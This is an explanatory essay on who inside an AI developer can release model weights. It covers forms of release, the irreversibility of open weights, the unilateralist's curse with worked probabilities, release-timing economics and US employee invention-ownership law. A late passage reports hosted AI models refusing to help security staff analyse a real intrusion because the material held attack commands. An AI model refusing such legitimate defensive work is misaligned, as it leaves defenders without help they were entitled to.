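# Who inside an AI developer holds the right to release a model

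## What it means to hold the right to release a model

An AI developer is a company, institute or university group that trains AI models. Training produces a file, and someone then has to decide who may use it. The developer can publish the file, keep the file and let outsiders use the model over the internet, confine the model to its own staff, or shelve it. A person holds the *right to release* a model if they can, without anyone else's permission, make it available beyond the people who built it. Organisations act through people, so a developer can *withhold* a dangerous model, that is, keep it or its file from release, only as long as no single person inside can lawfully or practically release it alone.

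The file contains the model's *weights*, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly published models, defines as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Large models have billions of them. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, distinguishes the weights from training code, which governs how the model learns from data, and inference code, which runs the finished model on a user's input. Most of what the training money buys ends up in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, yet anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

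The file is also easy to move. The larger version of VibeVoice, a Microsoft speech model, is 17.6 gigabytes in the downloadable copy on AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under two and a half minutes, and a file a hundred times larger in about four hours.

### The forms a release can take

With *hosted access*, the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Users send requests and receive answers, while the weights stay on those computers. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of Midjourney's image application and Claude 4, which other companies' software can call through a programming interface. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model (adjust it with extra training) without seeing the weights.

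In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with R1. Licences for these releases vary in how much they restrict use. Nobel and colleagues contrast DeepSeek's permissive terms with those of Llama 3.1, which require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta.

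A developer that publishes a paper or code reveals its method but keeps the weights. Published training code lets others replicate and check the work, but they still have to find the data and pay for the computing. Publishing a paper or code is therefore a weaker form of release than publishing the weights, though the developer can't take back either one.

Someone who opens a model to a few hundred colleagues has made a release decision, even if no announcement follows. Outsiders notice this form of release least. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, or use by a developer's own staff, examined how company policies use the word "deploy" and found that most left room for a meaning wider than public or commercial release. Some explicitly included internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a model may serve staff first and the public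 later, or never leave the company. Staff can also use a model to design and train its successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) asks developers to state which internal uses they prohibit, and suggests that they disclose what share of model-generated changes a human reviews.

One model can pass through several of these forms, with a separate decision at each step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered hosted access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

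### Why a developer can withdraw hosted access but not published weights

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer keeps when it hosts a model: it can monitor use, limit how fast anyone sends requests, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads. The new holder can strip out the safety training, build the model into an automated agent and pass the result on, without the developer's help or knowledge.

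Events in June 2026 showed how fast a host can act. At 5:21 pm on June 12, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and it announced that day that it was doing so. It said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. On July 1, ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was widely available again, but Mythos 5 had returned only for a select group of government-approved US organisations. Switching a model off stops further use, but users keep the answers they already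 have.

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft openly released VibeVoice, a model that can produce up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose and that it had removed the text-to-speech code. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft also took down the weights of the larger version that day, but another user had uploaded a full copy the day before. AEmotion Studio still distributes that copy, along with the removed code, which volunteers had preserved, and maintains that Microsoft's original permissive licence remains in force.

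Bengio and colleagues call removal from the main hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or rehosted. A developer that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for all users at once, while one that has published the weights has to rely on people to install the new version. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) had already called open release irreversible, and Tse and colleagues describe it as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one.

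### Ownership, permission, authority and access

People who argue over who has the right to release a model often mean different things by "right", and a person can have it in one sense without having it in the others. *Legal ownership* means that the model is one's property, in whatever sense the law treats weights as property. *Permission under contract* is what an employment agreement or a licence allows a particular person to do with the model. *Official authority* comes from the organisation's rules, which name the person or body that gives the *sign-off*, the formal decision that a release may go ahead. *Practical ability* means having an account, a password or a disk that lets one copy the file.

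Take an invented lab of 200 people, organised as a company, that has just trained a new model.

| | Owns the weights? | What the contract permits | Official authority | Can copy the file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | No | Using the weights at work; publishing papers her manager has approved | None | Yes, for models she trains |
| Her manager | No | Publishing papers the lab has approved | Approves his team's papers; opens models to the lab's staff | No |
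| Chief executive | No, though he holds shares in the company | Acting and signing for the company | Signs off hosted access and open-weight release | No |
| Systems administrator | No | Copying the weights for backup and repair | None | Yes, for every model |

The company owns the weights because each of the four signed an *invention assignment*, a contract term that transfers work-related inventions to the employer. Suppose tests show that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the chief executive decides to withhold it. The researcher disagrees because she thinks the people who defend computer networks need it now. She has no authority to publish the weights and her contract forbids it, but her account has access to the file, so she could upload it this evening. The company could then dismiss her and sue her, but neither step would undo the release.

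In the reverse case, the chief executive wants to publish and everyone else objects. He cannot copy the file himself, so he tells the administrator to do it. If the administrator refuses, the chief executive can give the order to someone else. The refusal delays the release, perhaps long enough for the board to hear of it, but does not decide whether the model is released.

The manager has the authority to open the model to all 200 employees, and the chief executive may not learn of it until the following week. If staff use the model through an internal interface, only the people who could already copy the model file can do so, say twelve researchers and two administrators. If he gives staff the file itself, all 200 can copy it. The organisation chart doesn't show this difference, because it only names the person who can approve an open-weight release.

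The four senses also distinguish a *leak* from a *unilateral release*, which look identical from outside because the public gets the same file. In a leak, someone without permission to publish the weights makes them public, as the researcher would by uploading the file. In a unilateral release, the publisher claims the right to publish, but others who claim a say have not agreed. This can happen when two organisations build a model together and each believes it owns the result. Courts may treat leaks and unilateral releases very differently.

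### Releasing, blocking and the four allocations

A *veto* is the power to stop a release that others want. People often have this power without the right to release, or the reverse. In the invented lab, the manager can block a researcher's paper but cannot publish the weights, while the researcher can, in practice, publish the weights but cannot stop the chief executive from publishing them. A veto also binds only people who ask first. It can still do some good after a hosted model launches, because the host can switch the model off, but a veto on publishing weights must come before the upload to have any effect.

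A lab can distribute these powers in four basic ways: one person decides, a group votes, anyone may release, or anyone may block. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, supply a simple way to compare them. In their model, *n* people each judge a project, and it goes ahead if at least *k* of them approve. If each person approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the project passes with probability

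P = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*. Setting *k* to 1 means that anyone may release, and setting it to *n* means that anyone may block. For illustration, let each person approve a release that ought to go ahead 80% of the time and one that ought not to 10% of the time.

| Allocation | Good releases that go ahead | Bad releases that go ahead |
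|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 80% | 10% |
| Three of five must approve | 94% | 0.9% |
| Any one of five may release | 99.97% | 41% |
| Any one of five may block | 33% | 0.001% |

The people and their judgement are the same in the last three rows, and only the rule differs. When any of the five may release the model, the most optimistic one decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the resulting excess of action among well-meaning people the unilateralist's curse, and treats the lone veto as the same problem in reverse. For model weights, the two errors differ in one respect, because the group can later persuade someone who wrongly blocked a release but can't recall weights it wrongly released. Assuming that people err independently makes the vote look better than it is and exaggerates the other differences.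 Colleagues who read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes, and the more they do, the closer every row comes to the first.

Which rule a lab should prefer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best level of consensus rises as bad projects become more common or more damaging. Suppose half of all proposed releases are bad. With the figures above, and ignoring the reviewers' time, requiring three approvals out of five gives the best expected result when a bad release does between about 1 and 25 times as much harm as a good one does good. Above that, requiring four is better, and requiring all five is best only when the ratio exceeds roughly 900. A hosted release that the developer can end within hours probably has a low ratio. An open-weight release of a model that helps people attack computer networks could have a very high one, so a lab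 has reason to use different rules for the two.

All of this concerns official authority, which is separate from the practical ability to release a model. Unless the lab has built its systems to prevent it, anyone who can read the weights file can release the model. The invented lab could require all five members of a board to approve an open-weight release, and each of the fourteen employees who can read the file could still publish the weights alone. Ownership and contracts may deter them, and technical controls may stop them, to a degree that differs from lab to lab. We therefore need to ask how both the written rule and the access list change what a lab can withhold.

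## How the number of people who can release a model affects what stays withheld

The more people at a lab who can release a model alone, the less likely a harmful model is to stay withheld. This is true even if everyone there wants what is best for the world and they disagree only about whether releasing the model would achieve it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) gave a simple model of this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind their 2016 article.

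### The curse in numbers

Let *V* be the true value of a release to everyone affected: positive if it does more good than harm, negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*. Each of *N* people forms an estimate, which equals *V* plus a random error, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. The errors average out to zero, so nobody leans towards optimism, and they are independent, so one person's mistake says nothing about another's. When *V* is negative, *p* is the probability that a given person wrongly arrives at a positive estimate. The probability *P* that at least one person does so, and the harmful model gets out, is

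P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one person correctly holds back, and (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that all of them do.

Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a release with *V* = −1 does about as much harm as the size of a person's typical error in judging it. Each person has a 15.9% chance of mistaking such a release for a good one. The table also shows releases two and three times as harmful.

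| People who can each release alone | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99% | 24% |

The last column starts so low because people rarely mistake a very harmful release for a good one. But if all 200 employees of the invented lab could publish the weights on their own judgement, as in the last row, even the V = −3 model would be released about a quarter of the time. *N* counts only people who can release the model and would act on their own estimate. Most employees with access to a weights file would not publish it against orders, so the chance of a leak depends on how many would, as well as on how many have access.

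This can happen even if no one is selfish or biased, because the group acts on its highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Bidders at auctions face the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because whoever values the item most wins it and has probably overvalued it. In one of the paper's historical examples, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, and each of them kept the secret. But staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite.

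### What vetoes cost

A lab can lower *P* by requiring more people to agree. The next table compares the harmful release, V = −1, with an equally beneficial one, V = +1, using the same errors.

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five may release | 58% | 99.99% |
| Two of three must agree | 7% | 93% |
| Both of two must agree | 2.5% | 71% |
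| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring two signatures almost always prevents the harmful release, but it also blocks 29% of the beneficial ones. Requiring five signatures blocks most beneficial releases. The decision now rests with the most pessimistic reviewer instead of the most optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can stop a resolution that the other four support.

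Requiring a second person's approval helps less than it seems to. In each row, subtracting the percentage of harmful proposals approved from the percentage of beneficial ones approved gives 68 points for a single decider, 68 for two people who must both agree, and 86 for two out of three. If harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common and the stakes are equal, a lab that requires both people to agree prevents some harmful releases but withholds an equal number of beneficial ones.

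In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compare an organisation in which either of two people can accept a project with one in which both must. The two organisations differ only on projects that split the reviewers, so requiring both approvals is better exactly when those projects lose money on average. A split verdict should therefore usually stop an open-weight release, which can't be reversed, but need not stop a hosted trial, which can.

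Sah and Stiglitz also show that an organisation can reduce both errors by combining the two rules. Suppose two reviewers must both approve a release, but the proposer can appeal a refusal to a second, separate pair. With the error rates used here, the harmful release goes ahead 5% of the time and the beneficial one 91%, both better than with a single decider. The number of appeals has to be limited, though. A proposer who could go to ten pairs would get the harmful release through about 22% of the time, because each new pair is another chance to find two reviewers who will approve it. Sah and Stiglitz regard the time and money that extra reviews take as the only thing that stops an organisation from screening perfectly.

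Their model has some support from real decisions. *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance* (Csaszar, 2012) analysed more than 150,000 stock picks by 609 mutual funds and found that how a fund's managers shared out decisions affected how many investments they made and how often they made each type of error. Fund managers get quick feedback and can sell a bad stock, so the study is better evidence that structure matters than of how large its effect would be for AI releases.

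### Lifting the curse without giving everyone a veto

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, someone who could act or block alone, and who wants to serve the common good, should become less willing to use that power, by enough to cancel the group's bias.

People can first share their evidence and reasoning. If five people pool their estimates and act on the average, the V = −1 release goes ahead 1.3% of the time, compared with 58% if each acts alone and 3% if they take a majority vote. Colleagues at one lab can share information more easily than strangers, who may not know who else could act. But people often still disagree after a full briefing, and sometimes the briefing itself is dangerous. A lab that finds its model can help make a weapon may not want to give the details to everyone who could release the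 model.

Someone who can't consult the others can demand stronger evidence before releasing a model. Their decision matters only if nobody else releases it. In that case the others probably all judged it harmful, which is a reason to trust one's own favourable estimate less. The right threshold depends on how many people there are. The paper assumes that the true values of possible releases and the errors in people's estimates both follow a standard normal distribution, and that everyone knows this and uses the same rule. Each of two people should then release only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. With four people, the higher threshold cuts the chance of the V = −1 release from 50% to 9%, while the V = +1 release still goes ahead 94% of the time.

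That is a good result for people who never speak to each other, but it requires each of them to know how many others there are and to do the calculation honestly. The paper expresses doubt that people can reason this way in practice.

The third remedy is deference, which means people keep their own opinion but let someone else decide. The paper's example of how little this requires is a rule that the tallest person able to act makes the decision. Height has nothing to do with judgement, yet the rule removes the bias toward release. In the table above, a single decider wrongly releases 16% of the time and wrongly withholds 16% of the time, so the errors are balanced. When any of five people can release, the group wrongly releases 58% of the time and hardly ever wrongly withholds. The rule can't improve the tallest person's judgement, so if she is careless or badly wants the model out, the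 group's decision will reflect that. The same is true of a lab that leaves every release to its chief executive.

A majority vote does better, since one person's error rarely changes the result. But someone has to decide who votes, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that counting only those able to act can skew the outcome, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may have dropped out earlier. At an AI lab, researchers who resigned over safety would have no vote. If outsiders are included, they may be unable to judge dangerous information without first learning it, as a note in the 2013 version mentions.

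*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a group of scientists who all reason strategically and can each publish a risky paper. If everyone with a favourable impression of the paper publishes it, then the fact that nobody else has done so is strong evidence against it, and a rational scientist would stay silent. But if everyone stays silent for that reason, their silence is not evidence either way, and she should trust her own impression again. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish with some fixed probability.

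The post gives the example of 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, where the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Solving the equations for that case gives each person who favours release a probability of about 15% of acting on that impression. A harmful paper then appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their impression. Adding more people hardly changes the 43%, whereas in the original model release becomes nearly certain as the group grows. But a majority vote among the same 15 people would approve the harmful paper less than 2% of the time, which is why the post recommends collaboration.

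### Colleagues who share information, biases and a payroll

All of these figures depend on people erring independently, which colleagues don't. Suppose half the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as a flawed safety test, and half from their separate judgement. The chance that at least one of five people releases the V = −1 model then falls from 58% to 41%, and for twenty people it falls from 97% to 65%. But the chance that a majority of five approves the model rises from 3% to 11%. Voting still has an advantage, but a smaller one, and adding voters does little to reduce the error they all share.

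A bias that everyone shares does more damage. Suppose the prospect of revenue or prestige adds one unit to every estimate. The V = −1 release now looks neutral on average, so each person approves it half the time, and so does a majority of any size group. It goes out 97% of the time if any one of five people can release it, and 3% of the time if all five must agree. Requiring all five to agree still lets the V = +1 release through 89% of the time, because the reviewers' optimism offsets the strictness of the rule. A lab whose staff lean towards release should therefore want more vetoes than it would if they were unbiased.

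If the lab's staff instead lean towards caution by the same amount, letting any of the five release a model works well, with 97% of the beneficial releases going ahead and only 11% of the harmful ones. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a note that the curse can usefully offset shared pessimism, though they think such cases may be rare. Much of the case for letting individuals release models depends on whether people inside AI labs are, on balance, too reluctant to release them.

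Commercial interest could push a developer toward either withholding a model or releasing it. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of open-weight release, that hosting a model protects a developer's subscription income and its hold over customers. A developer may then withhold weights that the public would be better off having, and give safety as the reason. Publishing the weights can also be profitable, because it draws other companies to the developer's technology or undercuts a rival's product, while people outside the company bear the harm from misuse. Which incentive is stronger depends on the company's business, so the number of people who sign off is a poor guide to whether they are all wrong in the same direction.

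Career concerns can also affect how reviewers vote. The standard finding is that committees that require unanimity make poor use of what their members know, but *A rationale for unanimity in committees* shows that this can change when members personally gain or lose from how they vote. Under majority rule, each member can avoid casting an uncomfortable vote and hope that enough others will cast it, while unanimity makes all members equally responsible for the outcome, which encourages honesty. A reviewer who fears for her job if she opposes the company's main product is in roughly this position, although a veto that others can trace to her may also expose her to more pressure.

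### The argument that unilateral action has mostly done good

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, thinks people are usually too timid. He cites Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, as people who did great good without their society's approval. Dissenters already face lawsuits, lost promotions and worse, Hornbein argues, and a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle. He also lists Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false. Petrov prevented something from happening, so his example supports letting one person veto an action more than it supports letting one person take it.

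"The Unilateralist's Curse" had already conceded much of this. The 2013 version acknowledges that its principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this implication embarrassing. It offers several possible explanations. People may remember the unilateral actions that succeeded and forget the ones that failed, such as Thomas Austin's decision in 1859 to bring a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, where their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Humanity may also have been lucky, since many separate gambles on new knowledge could amount to one big bet on science that happened to turn out well. Or past societies may have been so deferential that a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right level of deference.

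These explanations lead to different advice. If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If unilateral action was correcting for too much conformity that still persists, adopting the principle could make things worse by removing that correction.

Both sides discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with the same security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that the model of the curse doesn't cover his case, because many of those colleagues had taken part in the conduct that the papers revealed and were not judging the common good. That is a fair point, and it applies to AI labs too, since an employee who discovers that executives are hiding a danger is not in a group of well-meaning people with different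 estimates. The 2013 paper adds that a rule against acting alone makes powerful groups better at coordinating, which is undesirable for some of them.

Such an employee doesn't necessarily need the right to publish weights. Ellsberg released documents about what the government had done, and an AI employee can likewise reveal a company's conduct without releasing its model. Revealing conduct carries very different risks from releasing a model. Hornbein himself makes an exception for weapons technology, which he agrees warrants particular caution. We can learn little from his list of heroes about releases that nobody can reverse and that could arm people who mean harm.

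Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. Markets, likewise, benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas most people consider worthless. Armstrong expects the curse to matter for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has no such protection ready. He names future AI as a case of all three.

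By that reasoning, a lab risks little by letting any researcher propose a release, since others will still test the model before anything happens. Letting any researcher upload the weights is much riskier, because no later check exists. The curse applies to the final, irreversible step, so a lab can encourage as much independent thinking as it likes before then.

### Whom withholding delays

People at more than one lab can make a capability public. If a rival will soon publish an equally capable model, a veto inside the first lab only delays public access to that capability. Outsiders may shorten the delay by rebuilding the model, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Commey asks who has to wait during that delay.

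Commey's model divides people into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, build their own or find a foreign substitute. Defenders are the many scattered organisations and volunteers who protect software, and most have fewer ways to get a model. Opportunistic attackers have almost none and depend on easy public access. While the developer withholds its model, each of the first two groups obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. With Commey's starting values, the average wait is 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

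Immediate release then adds to a group's expected capability after *t* years by

ΔC = q · e^(−λt)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that it would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds 0.50q to the defenders after one year and 0.39q to the sophisticated adversaries. Withholding has held back the defenders more. Opportunistic attackers, however, gain almost the full *q*, and so the formula alone can't settle whether to release. Nor do the defenders always gain more than the sophisticated adversaries. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, and release helps them more, by 0.68 to 0.61.

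Commey ranks the options by adding up each policy's benefits and harms over time, counting later years less, and subtracting a one-time penalty for the risk of releasing weights that nobody can take back. He then repeats the calculation for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The resulting welfare totals are negative here, so less negative is better.

| Policy | Welfare with starting values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
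|---|---|---|
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, open weights later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Permanent withholding works best when opportunistic misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. The share of cases that favour restricted access is 2.5% when misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it is in the highest. Safeguards on open weights still deter casual misusers, even though an expert can remove them.

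A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute for the model. With the starting values, a selected defender has about a 70% chance of doing this within a year. If defenders are five times slower and adversaries about four times faster, the chance is 11%, and even an unlimited head start would not raise it much. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which also models release timing, finds that the value of releasing to defenders first depends on how far the new model surpasses the one attackers already have, not on its absolute capability.

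Withholding a model's weights can deprive defenders of a tool they need. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Commey notes that the incident was not a controlled comparison and doesn't show that publishing weights would have prevented the break-in.

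Commey chose the model's inputs to illustrate competing mechanisms and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages in the table are not probabilities. Restricted access is best in 32.3% of cases when he widens the input ranges and in 7.7% when he narrows them. The model also leaves out sudden events that would give everyone a substitute at once, and it treats every substitute as either adequate or useless. Nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders really wait. The closest evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap between releases may differ a good deal from the time an under-resourced hospital or a foreign intelligence service needs to put a model to use.

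For a developer, the useful part of this work is its list of things to find out before claiming that withholding a model gains time: who else has the capability, who would gain it from a release, and how quickly defenders could act. The answers may favour publishing. But Commey assumes that the laboratory can commit to whatever policy it announces, and that selected defenders don't leak their copies. With his starting values, the best plan is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years. A lab can carry out that plan only if nobody who can publish the weights decides to do so sooner.

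## Who owns what an employee of a company builds

A researcher who owns a model can lawfully publish it without her colleagues' agreement. If her employer owns it, she needs the company's permission, and only people who can act for the company have a legal right to release it. US companies own nearly everything their staff build at work. Copyright law gives them much of it automatically, but patent law initially gives an invention to its inventor, so companies use contracts to get the rest.

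### What an employer owns without a contract

Under the US Copyright Act, anything an employee writes within the scope of her job is a *work made for hire*. The employer is legally the author and owns the copyright from the start, unless both sides have agreed otherwise in a signed document. To decide whether a work falls within the job, courts usually ask whether the company hired her for that kind of work, whether she did it mainly during working hours and at the workplace, and whether she meant at least partly to serve the employer. Training code that a lab's researcher writes during working hours easily qualifies, and so do the weights, if copyright protects them at all.

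Most freelancers fall outside this rule. A work by an independent contractor counts as made for hire only if it belongs to one of nine categories in the Act, such as translations and atlases, and both sides sign a document saying so. Software isn't on the list. If a lab pays a contractor for training code without getting a written transfer of the copyright, the lab can probably use the code, but the contractor owns the copyright. She may also publish the code unless she has promised to keep it secret.

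The default is the opposite for inventions, which belong to the employee who made them. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court traced this principle back to 1790 and repeated that employing someone does not transfer the rights to their inventions. Under an exception called the *hired-to-invent rule*, an employee paid to solve a particular problem must hand over the rights to the solution. Courts read this exception narrowly. In *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp.* (1933), the Supreme Court let two employees in the radio section of the government's Bureau of Standards keep their patents on ways to run radio equipment on household alternating current, because the Bureau employed them to do research but had not assigned them this problem.

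The government could still use those inventions free of charge under what lawyers call a *shop right*. An employer gets this right when an employee makes an invention using the employer's time, materials or equipment. The employer can use the invention in its own business, but it can't sell the right separately from the business or stop the employee from licensing the invention to a competitor. A shop right would therefore give almost no help to a lab that wanted to withhold a dangerous method, because the researcher could still pass the method on.

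### "Agree to assign" and "hereby assign"

Companies therefore ask new employees to sign an invention assignment, and a small difference in its wording can decide who owns an invention. In 1988 Mark Holodniy joined Stanford University as a research fellow and signed a form saying he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor arranged for him to work at Cetus, a California company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Before letting him in, Cetus had him sign a visitor's agreement stating that he "will assign and do hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of his access.

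Over nine months, Holodniy and Cetus employees devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. He took the method back to Stanford, which tested it and obtained three patents. Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus's business and sold test kits based on the method. In 2005, Stanford sued Roche for infringement.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, read Stanford's form as a promise to transfer rights later and Cetus's form as the transfer itself. According to the patent law firm Klarquist, "agree to assign" gives the employer only an equitable right, which means it can ask a court to make the employee complete the transfer, while "hereby assign" passes legal title automatically as soon as the invention exists. When Holodniy later signed his rights over to Stanford, he had none left to give. Roche was a co-owner, so Stanford could not sue it.

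The Supreme Court upheld the result by seven votes to two, but it decided a separate question about federally funded research and expressly declined to review how the lower court had read the two forms. Holland & Knight's *Universities and Other Federal Contractors Need Assignments to Retain Title to Inventions* (2011) says the dissent wanted to send the case back to clear up the ambiguity. Because that didn't happen, the law firm advises employers to put both phrases in their contracts. The Federal Circuit has kept to its approach. In an opinion that FindLaw reproduces, it ruled that a University of Michigan bylaw on ownership did not transfer a professor's inventions automatically.

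An AI lab could lose control of a method in the same way. Suppose its researcher has only promised to assign her future inventions to the lab, then spends three months at a partner company, where she signs a "hereby assign" form. The partner now owns her share of any patentable method she devises there. Under US law, each co-owner of a patent can use the invention and license it to others without asking the rest, unless they have agreed otherwise, so the partner could spread the method without anyone at the lab having approved it.

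The wording of an employment contract's assignment clause matters less for code that staff write as part of their jobs, because the employer is the author and needs no transfer. A patent applicant normally has to let the patent office publish the method, so a lab that wants to withhold something will usually keep it as a trade secret and rely on the contract's confidentiality terms.

### What AI developers' contracts contain

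AI developers rarely publish their employment contracts, but lawsuits and departing staff have revealed some terms. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which Elon Musk's AI company filed against a former engineer, quotes the agreement every xAI employee must sign. The agreement defines "Inventions" far more broadly than patentable work, covering software, data, know-how and "any other work product". That last phrase easily includes model weights, which the complaint separately lists among xAI's trade secrets. Employees may not disclose, use or publish confidential information, during or after their employment, unless their work requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it.

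Under the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee, all "proprietary information", including computer programs, data and trade secrets, is OpenAI's "sole and exclusive property". The employee may not disclose any of it without written consent from the chief operating officer. The papers also keep in force the Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement that the employee signed on joining.

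These terms deny ordinary staff the legal right to release a model, but they are much looser about executives. As xAI describes its agreement, any officer can exempt an employee from the ban on publishing, while OpenAI's documents give that power only to the holder of one specified position. If a company with eight officers had no other rule, any one of them could approve a release, so the most optimistic would in effect decide. Internal rules on model releases may well be stricter, but an employee who published with an officer's written approval would have a good defence against a claim of breach of contract.

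The xAI case also gives an idea of how quickly a company can enforce a contract. According to the complaint, the engineer copied confidential files to his own storage on July 25, 2025 and resigned three days later. xAI noticed the copying on August 11, during a routine review of security logs, and sued on August 28. On September 2 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025). The order required the engineer to surrender his devices and accounts for examination, barred him from disclosing the material, and kept him out of generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files.

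The judge issued the order within five days of the suit, which is quick for a court, but 39 days after the alleged copying. xAI feared that a competitor would use its files, and an order can still prevent that weeks later. If someone had instead posted a model's weights publicly on July 25, the order would have come more than five weeks too late to prevent the release.

A contract also binds only the people who sign it. In a separate case, xAI accused OpenAI of poaching engineers to obtain xAI's secrets, and attached several employees' assignment agreements to its amended complaint (Beck Reed Riden, *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*). OpenAI had signed none of them, so xAI had to rely on trade secret law. A judge dismissed the case, and xAI appealed in August 2026 (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).

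### Work in the employee's own time

Some US states limit which inventions an employer can claim through an assignment. Under California's *Labor Code section 2870*, an employer can't claim an invention that an employee developed entirely on her own time, without using the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. An assignment can still cover the invention if it relates to the employer's business or to research the employer is doing or demonstrably expects to do, or if it results from work the employee did for the employer. Washington, Illinois and New York have similar laws.

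The first exception matters most to AI researchers. The law firm Hunton's *Employment law and patent law collide* notes that employers may claim inventions by current staff that relate to the business, so an evening project on language models is risky for anyone who works at a language model company. California's *Labor Code section 2872* (1979) requires employers to tell new staff about the protection in writing, but makes the employee prove that a project qualifies for it.

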